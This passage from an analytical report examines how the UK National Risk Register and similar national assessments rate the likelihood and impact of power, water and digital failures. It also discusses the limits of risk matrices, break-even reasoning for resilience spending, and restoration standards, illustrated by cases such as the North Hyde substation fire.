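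Labels are even more confusing for the 5–25% band, so the percentages are much safer to use than the words. In the 2026 guide, the government calls a 5–25% chance of a pandemic "high". British intelligence analysts, who use a standard vocabulary for probabilities, call the same range "highly unlikely". Both labels are defensible, since a 5–25% chance is high for a disaster, but the disaster will still probably not happen within the window.

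### Is 1–5% plausible for a national blackout?

Great Britain's 90 years without a total grid shutdown can't confirm the 1–5% likelihood rating, because even a grid that collapses on average once every 97 years would have a 40% chance of going 90 years without a collapse.

Similar grids provide a little more evidence. From 1976 to 2025, two of the five largest national grids in western Europe (Germany, France, Great Britain, Italy and Spain) collapsed almost completely, Italy's in September 2003 and Spain's in April 2025. Two collapses in 250 grid-years is one per 125 years. That gives a grid about a 4% chance of collapse in five years, which is within the government's band.

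This is only a rough check. With two events, the 95% confidence interval runs from one in about 1,000 years to one in 35 years, or from 0.5% to 13% in five years. The estimate also depends on what counts as a national blackout. A blackout in December 1978 cut off about three-quarters of France, and counting it would raise the rate to one per 83 years, or 5.8% in five years, which is in the next band up. Great Britain's grid also connects to its neighbours only through direct-current cables, so a collapse on the continent can't spread to it in the same way, but it gets less automatic support from them.

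The evidence therefore supports the 1–5% band about as well as it could support any single band, but it can't show that a national blackout is less likely than a major digital failure.

### How much the ratings move

The ratings in the UK government's *National Risk Register* barely changed between the 2023 and 2025 editions. Only three of the 11 key changes the government listed were new scores. It lowered the likelihood of physical attacks on infrastructure from 4 to 3, raised the likelihood of disruption to oil trade routes from 2 to 3, and raised the impact of African swine fever from 2 to 3. Scores for power cuts, floods, storms and space weather stayed the same, although the CrowdStrike failure happened between the two editions.

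The 2026 edition changed far more, raising the impact rating for water failure from minor, the lowest level, in 2025 to catastrophic, the highest. In the government's examples for each level, that is a change from a few deaths to more than a thousand, or from millions of pounds to tens of billions. The likelihood rating also rose, from the 1–5% band or lower to 5–25%.

The government said that further analysis had shown much greater effects on essential services than it had expected. Britain's pipes and treatment works did not become thousands of times more dangerous in a year, so the earlier rating was either badly wrong or described a much milder scenario. The impact score combines seven kinds of harm, and not all of them necessarily rose this much.

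The government also sharply raised its assessment of accidental disruption to space-based services, such as satellite communications, from a likelihood of 0.2–1% with moderate impact in 2025 to 5–25% with significant impact in 2026. The return period therefore fell from 500–2,500 years to 17–97 years.

The UK's National Risk Register added digital resilience failure in 2026, based on lessons from the CrowdStrike failure. The worst case includes the shutdown of communications, transport, border control and financial systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The government's uncertainty range for this risk runs from a 1% chance to more than 25%, and from moderate to catastrophic impact. That covers at least three of the five likelihood bands and three of the five impact levels, or at least nine of the 25 cells in the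 government's summary chart, but the chart shows the risk in only one.

Large revisions show that the government corrects its mistakes, which is encouraging, but also that a published rating can be wrong by much more than one band, even for a service as familiar as tap water.

### Other national assessments

American analysts have more outage data but have reported it as averages, which hide the worst events. In a 2015 draft assessment of national risks, federal analysts counted 612 power outages from 2005 to 2014. Outages caused by hurricanes lasted 122 hours on average, and those caused by failures of the electrical system itself lasted 5.6 hours.

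These averages show that weather prolongs outages far more than equipment faults do. They are much less useful for judging how likely a disaster is, because a 100-year outage has a 90% chance of not appearing in a ten-year record. The decade they cover happened to fall between the August 2003 blackout and Hurricane Maria in 2017.

Adding one two-week outage to 99 electrical failures of 5.6 hours each would raise the average only to 8.9 hours, so the long outage would be hard to detect from the average. The average also gives an outage that affects 50,000 customers the same weight as one that affects 5 million.

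The analysts also estimated the hourly cost of a failure of the entire national grid, which would cut off about 140 million customers. This estimate doesn't measure how often to expect such a failure. The United States also doesn't have a single national grid, since its eastern, western and Texan grids run separately.

Another American tool, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's National Risk Index, compares expected yearly losses from natural hazards in different places. It has no category for outages, and its loss estimates cover people, buildings and crops rather than interrupted services. *Disaster Risk*, published by the US Government Accountability Office in September 2026, called for improvements to the index.

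Switzerland publishes more specific figures than Britain does. For each accident or natural hazard, its Federal Office for Civil Protection describes a scenario and estimates how many years pass on average between events like it, and how much damage, in francs, one would cause. In its 2020 assessment, the office ranked a winter electricity shortage lasting several months among the country's greatest risks, along with an influenza pandemic. It assesses such a shortage, in which the authorities would ration power, separately from a sudden blackout.

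The Swiss format makes it easier to add risks together and to notice when an estimate changes. A figure such as "once in 50 years" also looks more precise than a band from 17 to 97 years, but the Swiss don't have a longer record of national blackouts to base it on.

### The same outage under several headings

Long outages often result from other emergencies in the risk register. The UK government rates storms and regional power outages separately, but the Cabinet Office's *Regional failure of the electricity network* lists severe winds and flooded substations as possible causes of a regional outage. One of its examples is Storm Arwen, which cut power to more than a million British homes in November 2021 and left nearly 4,000 of them without it for over a week. An event like this could count as a storm, a regional power outage or both.

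Floods overlap with outages even more. In the worst case for river flooding, a large urban area floods for two weeks, and people then lose electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The register classifies this very long outage as a flood. Severe space weather can also cause local power cuts, according to the National Audit Office.

Water failures also overlap with other risks. In July 2007, a flood at the Mythe water treatment works in Gloucestershire left about 350,000 people without tap water, some of them for more than two weeks. The government recognises these links and warns that a national power outage could quickly disrupt water, communications and transport.

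A planner therefore can't read the chance of a long power cut from the rating for "national power outage" or "regional power outage". Suppose a national collapse, a regional fault and a river flood each have a 2% chance of cutting a city's power for a week in the next five years. If the three are independent, the city has a 5.9% chance of at least one such outage, which falls in the 5–25% band even though each cause would be listed in the 1–5% band.

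Adding up the published ratings would not fix this, because it could count the same storm twice. The percentages also apply to the whole country, not to any one place in it.

The ranking also depends on how finely the government divides each hazard. It lists coastal, river and surface water flooding separately, each with a 1–5% chance. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be between 3% and 14%, so a single entry for "major flooding" could have had the same likelihood rating as space weather. The combined chance is probably lower, because the storms that bring one kind of flood often bring another, but it is at least as high as the chance of the most likely of the three.

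### Different worst cases

Every scenario is one point on an exceedance curve, so its likelihood depends on which point the department chooses. A department that picks a milder worst case gets a higher likelihood and a lower impact. Two departments that agree about the science could still put the same hazard in different places on the chart.

This choice matters more for floods than for large blackouts, because floods have a thinner tail. For large blackouts, α is roughly 1, so planners have to make a scenario five times smaller to make it five times more likely, which is about one band. For a river with an α of 5, similar to that of Fishkill Creek, reducing the flow by 28% has the same effect. The likelihood of a "reasonable worst-case flood" is therefore very sensitive to how severe a flood the planners consider reasonable.

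"Reasonable" also means that planners leave out the most extreme possibilities. The 2023 register's worst case for a cyber attack on the grid was up to seven days to restore power, according to Professional Security. Puerto Rico's last customers waited about 11 months for power after Hurricane Maria. Britain has a stronger grid and milder storms, so a week may well be a sensible planning assumption, but an outage could last longer. The 1–5% rating for a national outage doesn't show how likely the grid is to stay down for a month.

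The rating for space weather may have a related problem, because a likelihood of 5–25% fits storms somewhat weaker than the one in 1859. If the likelihood score is for a weaker storm than the impact score, the risk will look too large next to risks whose two scores are for the same event.

### What a risk matrix can compare

A risk matrix is a chart with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. In the best-known critique of such charts, published in 2008, the risk analyst Tony Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than a tenth. Many pairs get the same rating even though one risk may be far greater than the other.

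The economic examples in the British register show how wide a range each cell covers. The table gives the chance over five years multiplied by the cost, as if cost alone determined the impact score.

| Cell | Example | Expected cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, 5–25% | Water failure | £500 million to £25 billion |
| Catastrophic, 1–5% | National power outage, as rated in 2025 | £100 million to £5 billion |
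| Significant, 5–25% | Digital resilience failure | £50 million to £2.5 billion |
| Significant, 1–5% | River flooding | £10 million to £500 million |
| Moderate, 1–5% | Regional power outage | £1 million to £50 million |

Each range of expected cost spans a factor of 50, and most of the ranges overlap. A digital failure with a 6% chance and a cost of £1 billion has an expected cost of £60 million. A flood with a 4% chance and a cost of £9 billion ranks lower on the matrix, but its expected cost is £360 million, six times as much. The matrix shows clearly which of two risks has the higher expected cost only when their cells are widely separated. Water failure, for instance, has a higher expected cost than a regional power outage at any point in their ranges.

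The top impact level has no upper limit, so events that differ enormously in severity can get the same rating. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom, and a blackout that killed 1,100 would be in the same row of the matrix. For risks with fat tails, much of the expected harm may come from events far above the threshold for "catastrophic".

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when the most likely risks are the least harmful. A simple matrix might divide likelihood at 50% and cost at £50 million, and rate a risk as medium if one of the two is above its dividing line and low if neither is.

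| Risk | Likelihood | Cost | Rating | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | £5 million | Medium | £3.5 million |
| B | 40% | £35 million | Low | £14 million |

Risk B has the lower rating but four times the expected cost. For any set of risks where the likelihood in per cent and the cost in millions add up to 75, as they do here, this matrix ranks every medium risk above every low one, even though every low risk has a higher expected cost than any medium one.

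National risks follow the same general pattern. In 2023, The Record noted that the most damaging risks in the British register were not very likely. But the British matrix handles this better than Cox's example does, because its scales are logarithmic. Events in each column are about five times as likely as those in the column to its left, and events in each row cause about a fifth as many deaths as those in the row above. Risks on the same diagonal therefore have similar expected deaths. By this measure, a national power outage with a likelihood of 1–5% and a digital failure with a likelihood of 5–25% are roughly equal.

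Averaging logarithmic scores gives misleading results, however. To protect sensitive information, the government groups some attacks and publishes their average score. Attacks with impact scores of 1 and 5 would average 3, which suggests a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. But if the attacks actually cost £1 million and £10 billion, the average cost is about £5 billion. Infosecurity Magazine reports identical scores for cyber attacks on data centres, water companies and the police, which is what this kind of averaging would produce. Those scores are probably little help in judging which of the three attacks is the most dangerous.

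### Preparing or predicting?

The government's main defence is that the register is a guide to preparation. In the 2025 edition, it stated that the worst-case scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely to happen. The government chooses scenarios that represent a wide range of emergencies, then looks for consequences they share, such as mass casualties or loss of power. Planners can prepare for these consequences without knowing which emergency will cause them.

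This is a good argument for many purposes. A hospital's backup generator works whether a storm, a solar flare or a software fault cut off grid power. The hospital needs to know how long its fuel must last, and a worst-case scenario can help with that even if its estimated likelihood is off by a factor of five. Broad likelihood bands also convey the uncertainty about events that have never happened better than exact percentages do.

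The register supports only rough comparisons between risks, because its categories overlap, it uses different kinds of worst case, and each cell of its matrix covers a wide range. The government therefore claims too much in its 2026 guide when it says that consistent scales let people "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions". Preparing for consequences that different emergencies share also requires knowing the total chance of losing power from all causes, which the matrix doesn't provide. A better register could show the chance of each major consequence as well as the chance of each emergency.

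A House of Lords committee raised similar concerns in 2021. It criticised the government's risk assessment as too secretive and too focused on individual risks, and thought the government paid too little attention to unlikely but extreme events and to the ways one emergency can lead to another. The government has since become more open. The 2023 register was the first based directly on the classified assessment, and the 2026 edition includes eight linked scenarios among its 95 entries.

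The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, based on its review of the classified assessment, recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty. The government now publishes more than one scenario for a risk if the consequences would be very different, as with national and regional power outages.

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) found that most plans still deal with a power outage, a water failure or a cyber attack separately, and that they are largely out of date because several could happen together. The government's own guide asks infrastructure companies to check how their plans would work if power and water failed at the same time, so the committee and the government mostly agree about the aim but disagree about how much has been achieved.

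The register also has limited influence. BCI found that just over 40% of organisations use national or industry risk registers to look for future threats. Only 3.4% of the professionals it surveyed named a pandemic or similar disease as a top concern for the next five to ten years, although the government ranks a pandemic as one of the two worst risks.

The government could test some of its ratings by counting how many of the worst cases it rated actually occur. The 2026 matrix has about 20 entries in the 5–25% band. If the ratings are right, between one and five of those worst cases should occur within their windows of two or five years. If ten occurred, that would suggest the government had underestimated the likelihoods, unless a single disaster had caused several of them.

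The lower bands are much harder to test. If the government rated ten independent risks at 0.5% in five years and each was really five times as likely, there would still be a 60% chance that none occurred in ten years.

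## What can planners decide when an estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten?

Planners who don't know whether an outage will occur once in 50 years or once in 500 can still calculate how likely it would have to be to justify a protective measure. This is the break-even probability:

break-even annual probability = annual cost of the measure / loss it would avert

Suppose a measure costs £10 million a year and would avert a £2 billion loss from an outage. It pays for itself if the outage has more than a 1-in-200 chance each year. At 1 in 50, it saves an average of £40 million a year, four times its cost. At 1 in 500, it saves £4 million, less than half its cost. Planners who can only place the chance between 1 in 50 and 1 in 500 therefore can't tell whether this measure is worth its cost, but they can still decide on the many measures whose break-even chance falls outside that range.

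| Annual cost | Loss averted | Break-even probability | Worth buying if the true chance is between 1 in 50 and 1 in 500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | £2 billion | 1 in 2,000 | Yes |
| £10 million | £2 billion | 1 in 200 | Depends on the chance |
| £50 million | £2 billion | 1 in 40 | No |
| £10 million | £6 billion | 1 in 600 | Yes |
| £10 million | £400 million | 1 in 40 | No |

### What information would settle the choice?

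A planner doesn't need an exact frequency even when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. Suppose a measure is worth buying if the annual chance of an outage is above 1 in 200, and the true chance is either 1 in 50 or 1 in 500. The measure is worth buying, on average, if the higher figure has more than a one-in-six chance of being right. A planner who considers the two equally likely should buy it, because their average is about 1 in 91, which is above the break-even chance.

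Waiting for more data would rarely help. If the planner starts out considering frequencies of 1 in 50 and 1 in 500 a year equally likely, it would take about 90 years without an outage to reduce the probability of the higher frequency to one in six. Even a study that revealed the true frequency would be worth at most £3 million a year. There is a 50% chance that it would find 1 in 500, which would save the planner a net £6 million a year, while a finding of 1 in 50 would not change the planner's decision.

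Studying an outage's consequences is often quicker than improving the estimate of its frequency. Engineers can find out within months whether a spare transformer fits or how long a hospital's fuel lasts. If they found that the measure would avert losses as high as £6 billion or as low as £400 million, planners could choose without a better frequency estimate.

### Restart plants in Australia

Australia's electricity market operator pays some power stations to be ready to restart the grid after a blackout. The Australian Energy Market Commission's *Review of the System Restart Standard* gives the aim as minimising the expected cost of a major blackout. Deloitte Access Economics' *Economic assessment of System Restart Ancillary Services in the NEM* (2016) calculated how many of these power stations each of six regions should have.

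The consultants took the operator's estimates of how quickly power would return with different numbers of plants, and allowed for the chance that a plant would be unavailable. They calculated the expected annual cost of a blackout by multiplying the energy customers would go without by its value and by the annual probability of a blackout. An extra plant was worth paying for if it reduced this expected cost by more than the price of its services.

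The probabilities came from fitting a power law and a Fréchet distribution to records of past power cuts. For New South Wales, the estimates ranged from one major blackout every 31 years to one every 45 years. A third restart plant there would have cost more than it was worth at either end of that range. In all six regions, the central recommendation matched the number of restart plants the operator already had.

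The range for New South Wales is suspiciously narrow. Its upper end is only 1.4 times its lower end, whereas three reasonable curves for the western North American grid gave return periods that differed by a factor of almost six. A much higher blackout frequency could have justified a third plant.

For South Australia, the central estimate was one major blackout in 18 years. The following month, storm damage blacked out the whole state for around 8 hours (AEMC, 2025). One blackout is compatible with the estimate but does little to confirm it.

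### How the assumed largest event changes the answer

Calculations of expected benefit are least reliable when losses have a very fat tail. Suppose outages costing at least £10 million occur once a year on average, and their costs follow a Pareto distribution. The table shows the expected annual loss if the analyst counts only outages up to an assumed maximum cost.

| Largest outage counted | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.7 |
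|---|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | £27 million | £46 million | £70 million |
| £10 billion | £29 million | £69 million | £162 million |
| £100 billion | £30 million | £92 million | £346 million |

When α is 1.5, raising the assumed maximum cost of an outage from £1 billion to £100 billion increases the expected loss by only 10%. When α is 0.7, similar to some estimates for outage costs, the same change increases the expected loss fivefold, to £346 million. More than half of that comes from outages costing over £10 billion, which would occur about once in 160 years. Few records contain even one such outage, so the result depends largely on the maximum the analyst chooses.

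Such an error matters less for measures that protect one site. A backup generator helps its hospital about as much whether a blackout covers a city or a country. Its value depends on how often and for how long the hospital loses power, rather than on the cost of the worst national blackout.

### Designing for a chosen event

Planners can also choose one severe event and require the system to withstand it. NERC does this for solar storms, even though published estimates of how often an extreme storm occurs differ by a factor of 13. Its standard TPL-007 sets a benchmark storm, which NERC expects about once in 100 years, with an electric field of 8 volts per kilometre at a high-latitude reference site. Utilities adjust this for their own location:

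local field = 8 V/km × latitude factor × ground factor

At a geomagnetic latitude of 50°, roughly that of northern Virginia, the latitude factor is about 0.3. With a ground factor of 0.8, the benchmark field is 1.9 V/km. Utilities then model whether the grid's voltage would collapse and whether the extra currents would overheat large transformers. If the grid fails this test, they must plan how to fix the problem.

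The benchmark gives every utility a clear task without requiring them to agree on a frequency, but choosing it still requires a judgement about which storms are too rare to design for. A grid that passes could fail in a slightly stronger storm, or in a place where the field is unusually strong. Love, Lucas and colleagues calculated that a Carrington-class storm could produce up to 30.3 V/km in part of Virginia. That figure is for a single location, so it is not directly comparable with the benchmark, which is an average over a wide area. NERC has since added a 12 V/km test for local peaks, but with the same adjustments this comes to only 2.9 V/km.

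### Setting a time limit for restoration

Great Britain's Electricity System Restoration Standard limits how long a total shutdown should last, however rarely one occurs. BEIS, then the government's business and energy department, announced it in the policy statement *Introducing a new ‘Electricity System Restoration Standard’* (2021). Blackouts of a similar scale abroad had convinced the government that a national shutdown was possible in Britain too.

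The standard takes full effect on 31 December 2026. Its targets are to restore 60% of demand within 24 hours and all of it within five days, and the 24-hour target applies separately to each of seven regions. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a draft plan, relies on black starts at several places at once, with other power stations joining later.

These other stations must be able to survive 72 hours without outside power. In 2025, the owners of 83% of the relevant generating capacity (60 of 72 GW) confirmed that their stations would meet this requirement by the deadline. The owners of 78% expected to meet all the requirements, and NESO considered that share enough to achieve the restoration targets.

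NESO cannot cut off the whole country's power to test the plan, so it relies mainly on a computer model, supported by exercises and tests of individual plants. The model assumes that the first block of customers regains power after 2.5 hours and that another follows every 10 minutes on average. At that rate, each starting point could reconnect about 130 blocks within 24 hours. If the average interval were 15 minutes, it could reconnect about 87.

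NESO calculated that the 10-minute interval would cut the time to reach 60% by about a third compared with existing capability. The model assumes that 5% of attempts to reconnect a block fail, and reducing this failure rate to 1% would cut the time by 24%. The risk to the plan that NESO gave the highest combined score is that its modelling assumptions, which were set by an industry group that no longer meets, may be out of date.

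Some of the supporting rules will also be late. In its draft plan, NESO expected a rule on reconnection speed in place before the deadline. According to NESO's *GC0186* (2026), a consultation published in September, the final proposals on switching speed and regional restoration plans will not reach the energy regulator, Ofgem, until May 2027. The delay need not prevent compliance, because the local network companies say they are confident of achieving the 10-minute interval anyway.

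A restoration time limit is most useful when the grid is intact. Spain's 16-hour restoration in 2025 would have met the 24-hour target. But NESO's main modelling assumptions do not include widespread damage to power lines, so meeting the standard would not guarantee a five-day recovery from a disaster like Hurricane Maria.

Australia also has a restart standard, and AEMC's *System Restart Standard* (2025) sets out a revised version that takes effect in July 2027.

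### Preparing for any cause

Measures that work against many causes are easier to justify than measures against one. Suppose five independent causes each have a 1-in-500 annual chance of cutting a city's power, and each outage would cost £2 billion. Spending £10 million a year to prevent the loss from one cause would save an average of £4 million a year, while spending the same amount to prevent the loss from all five would save £20 million.

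FEMA's *Power Outage Incident Annex* (2025), a United States federal plan for outages of more than 72 hours, takes this approach. It covers the consequences of a long outage whether the cause is a hurricane, a solar storm or a cyber attack. Utilities remain responsible for restoring power, while FEMA coordinates federal help to keep people alive.

FEMA expects to have too few resources for everyone, so its plan sets priorities in advance. In areas likely to regain power within two weeks, federal agencies would keep essential infrastructure running so that these areas could recover quickly and take in people from elsewhere. In the areas facing the longest outages, they would concentrate emergency aid on densely populated places or places where many people could not or would not leave.

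The plan also warns against relying too heavily on backup power. FEMA expects the failure rate of generators to rise to about 15% after 24 hours of continuous use. At that rate, if 200 essential sites each had one generator, about 30 could lose power. Diesel stored for more than a year can damage generators. Dialysis centres generally have no generators.

Planners still need to consider some causes separately. Fuel lorries may be able to use the roads normally after a cyber attack, but a hurricane may flood the roads. It works best to plan for the shared consequences first, then add details for particular emergencies.

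### The North Hyde fire

On 20 March 2025, a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London. The fire cut off 71,655 homes and businesses, according to *NESO’s North Hyde report* (2025), the response by the energy department (DESNZ) to an official review. It also disrupted a hospital, transport and three data centres, according to Building's *How government is seeking to reduce risk to critical national infrastructure*. Heathrow Airport had to close, even though nearly all customers had power again within a day and this was not a long outage as this report uses the term.

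Heathrow had three independent supply points and lost only one, but its internal network was arranged so that losing any one would cut power to critical systems. The airport planned to suspend operations while engineers rearranged the network. It expected this to take 10 to 12 hours, and it took about that long. The airport could have reduced this risk without knowing which substation would fail or why.

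Suppose a day's closure costs £100 million and a faster way to switch supplies costs £1 million a year. The faster system pays for itself if the airport would otherwise lose a supply point, from any cause, more than once in 100 years on average. The fire was the first in a working transformer of this type in Britain since 2013, but such fires are only one of the ways an airport can lose a supply point.

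National averages give little indication of this kind of weakness. Britain's transmission system was 99.999930% reliable in 2023/24, equivalent to about 22 seconds without supply over the year.

The government responded with 20 actions. Several aimed to prevent another fire, because North Hyde had not received essential maintenance and lacked the fire barriers that newer substations have. Ofgem also began investigating the owner's maintenance (UK government, 2025). Other actions aimed to help essential services cope with any loss of power. Britain had no general requirement for these services to keep operating during a power cut, and network companies did not know which customers the government considered critical.

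The government has not yet committed to such a requirement. It said its Energy Resilience Strategy would consider standards for essential services. In July 2026, it still planned to publish the strategy later that year, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

### Stress tests

A stress test, in which planners assume a failure and check how the system would cope, can reveal weaknesses like Heathrow's before an outage. Stress tests are most informative when the severity increases in steps. For example, NESO asks power stations how long they would need to restart after 12, 24, 36 and 72 hours without outside power. A station that restarts easily after 24 hours but not after 36 may be limited by a battery or fuel tank that is cheap to enlarge.

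The British government also tests itself against the worst cases in its risk assessment. In 2026 it reviewed 23 emergency response capabilities and, for the first time, had a dedicated team challenge the results. This review is internal, so outsiders cannot check how severe the tests were or how well the government did.

Once a stress test has revealed a weakness, planners can compare the cost of fixing it with the loss the fix would prevent, or decide that some services need protection regardless of how the two compare.

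### Rank by benefit or guarantee a minimum?

The best argument for ranking measures by expected benefit is that money spent on one risk cannot be spent on another. If £10 million a year would avert £4 million of blackout losses or £30 million of flood losses, choosing the blackout measure leaves people worse off overall. Planners can also rank two measures that reduce the damage from a blackout without knowing how often blackouts occur. Suppose one costs £10 million a year and would avert £2 billion of losses when a blackout happens, while the other costs £5 million a year and would avert £1.5 billion. The second averts more loss per pound, whatever the frequency. Planners need the frequency only to decide whether either measure is worth buying or to compare them with protection against other hazards.

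This approach can leave a few people with very long outages. Suppose the same money could spare either 10,000 city customers one hour without power or 50 remote customers a whole week. The city option saves 10,000 customer-hours and the remote option saves 8,400, so ranking by customer-hours puts the city first. But a week without heating can be dangerous, while an hour is usually only a nuisance. Analysts can give the later hours of an outage more weight, but then the ranking depends on the weights they choose.

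*Britain cannot afford a postcode lottery in energy resilience* (Rhodes, 2026) describes this inequality after Storm Arwen, when around 40,000 customers had no power for more than three days. Those who waited more than a week were mostly in remote rural areas. The strongest argument for guaranteed minimum protection is that people who depend on medical equipment or electric heating can suffer harm that later compensation cannot undo. A fixed minimum is also easier to enforce than a standard calculated from a disputed frequency.

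However, minimum protection can be very expensive, and its cost per person helped still depends on how often outages happen. Suppose a three-day limit on outages would cost £20 million a year and help 40,000 homes in each storm like Arwen. The limit would cost £2,500 for each home helped in a storm if such storms came every 5 years, and £25,000 if they came every 50 years. Planners might protect more people by spending the money on something else, such as portable generators for the most vulnerable households.

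Planners can combine the two approaches. Before the British government set its restoration standard, a task group weighed the cost of faster recovery against the low likelihood and high impact of a national blackout. Planners can also calculate a break-even frequency for any proposed minimum. If a minimum pays for itself only when outages occur at least once every five years, and even the most pessimistic estimate is one in 50 years, planners can justify it only on grounds of fairness or harm that the calculation leaves out.
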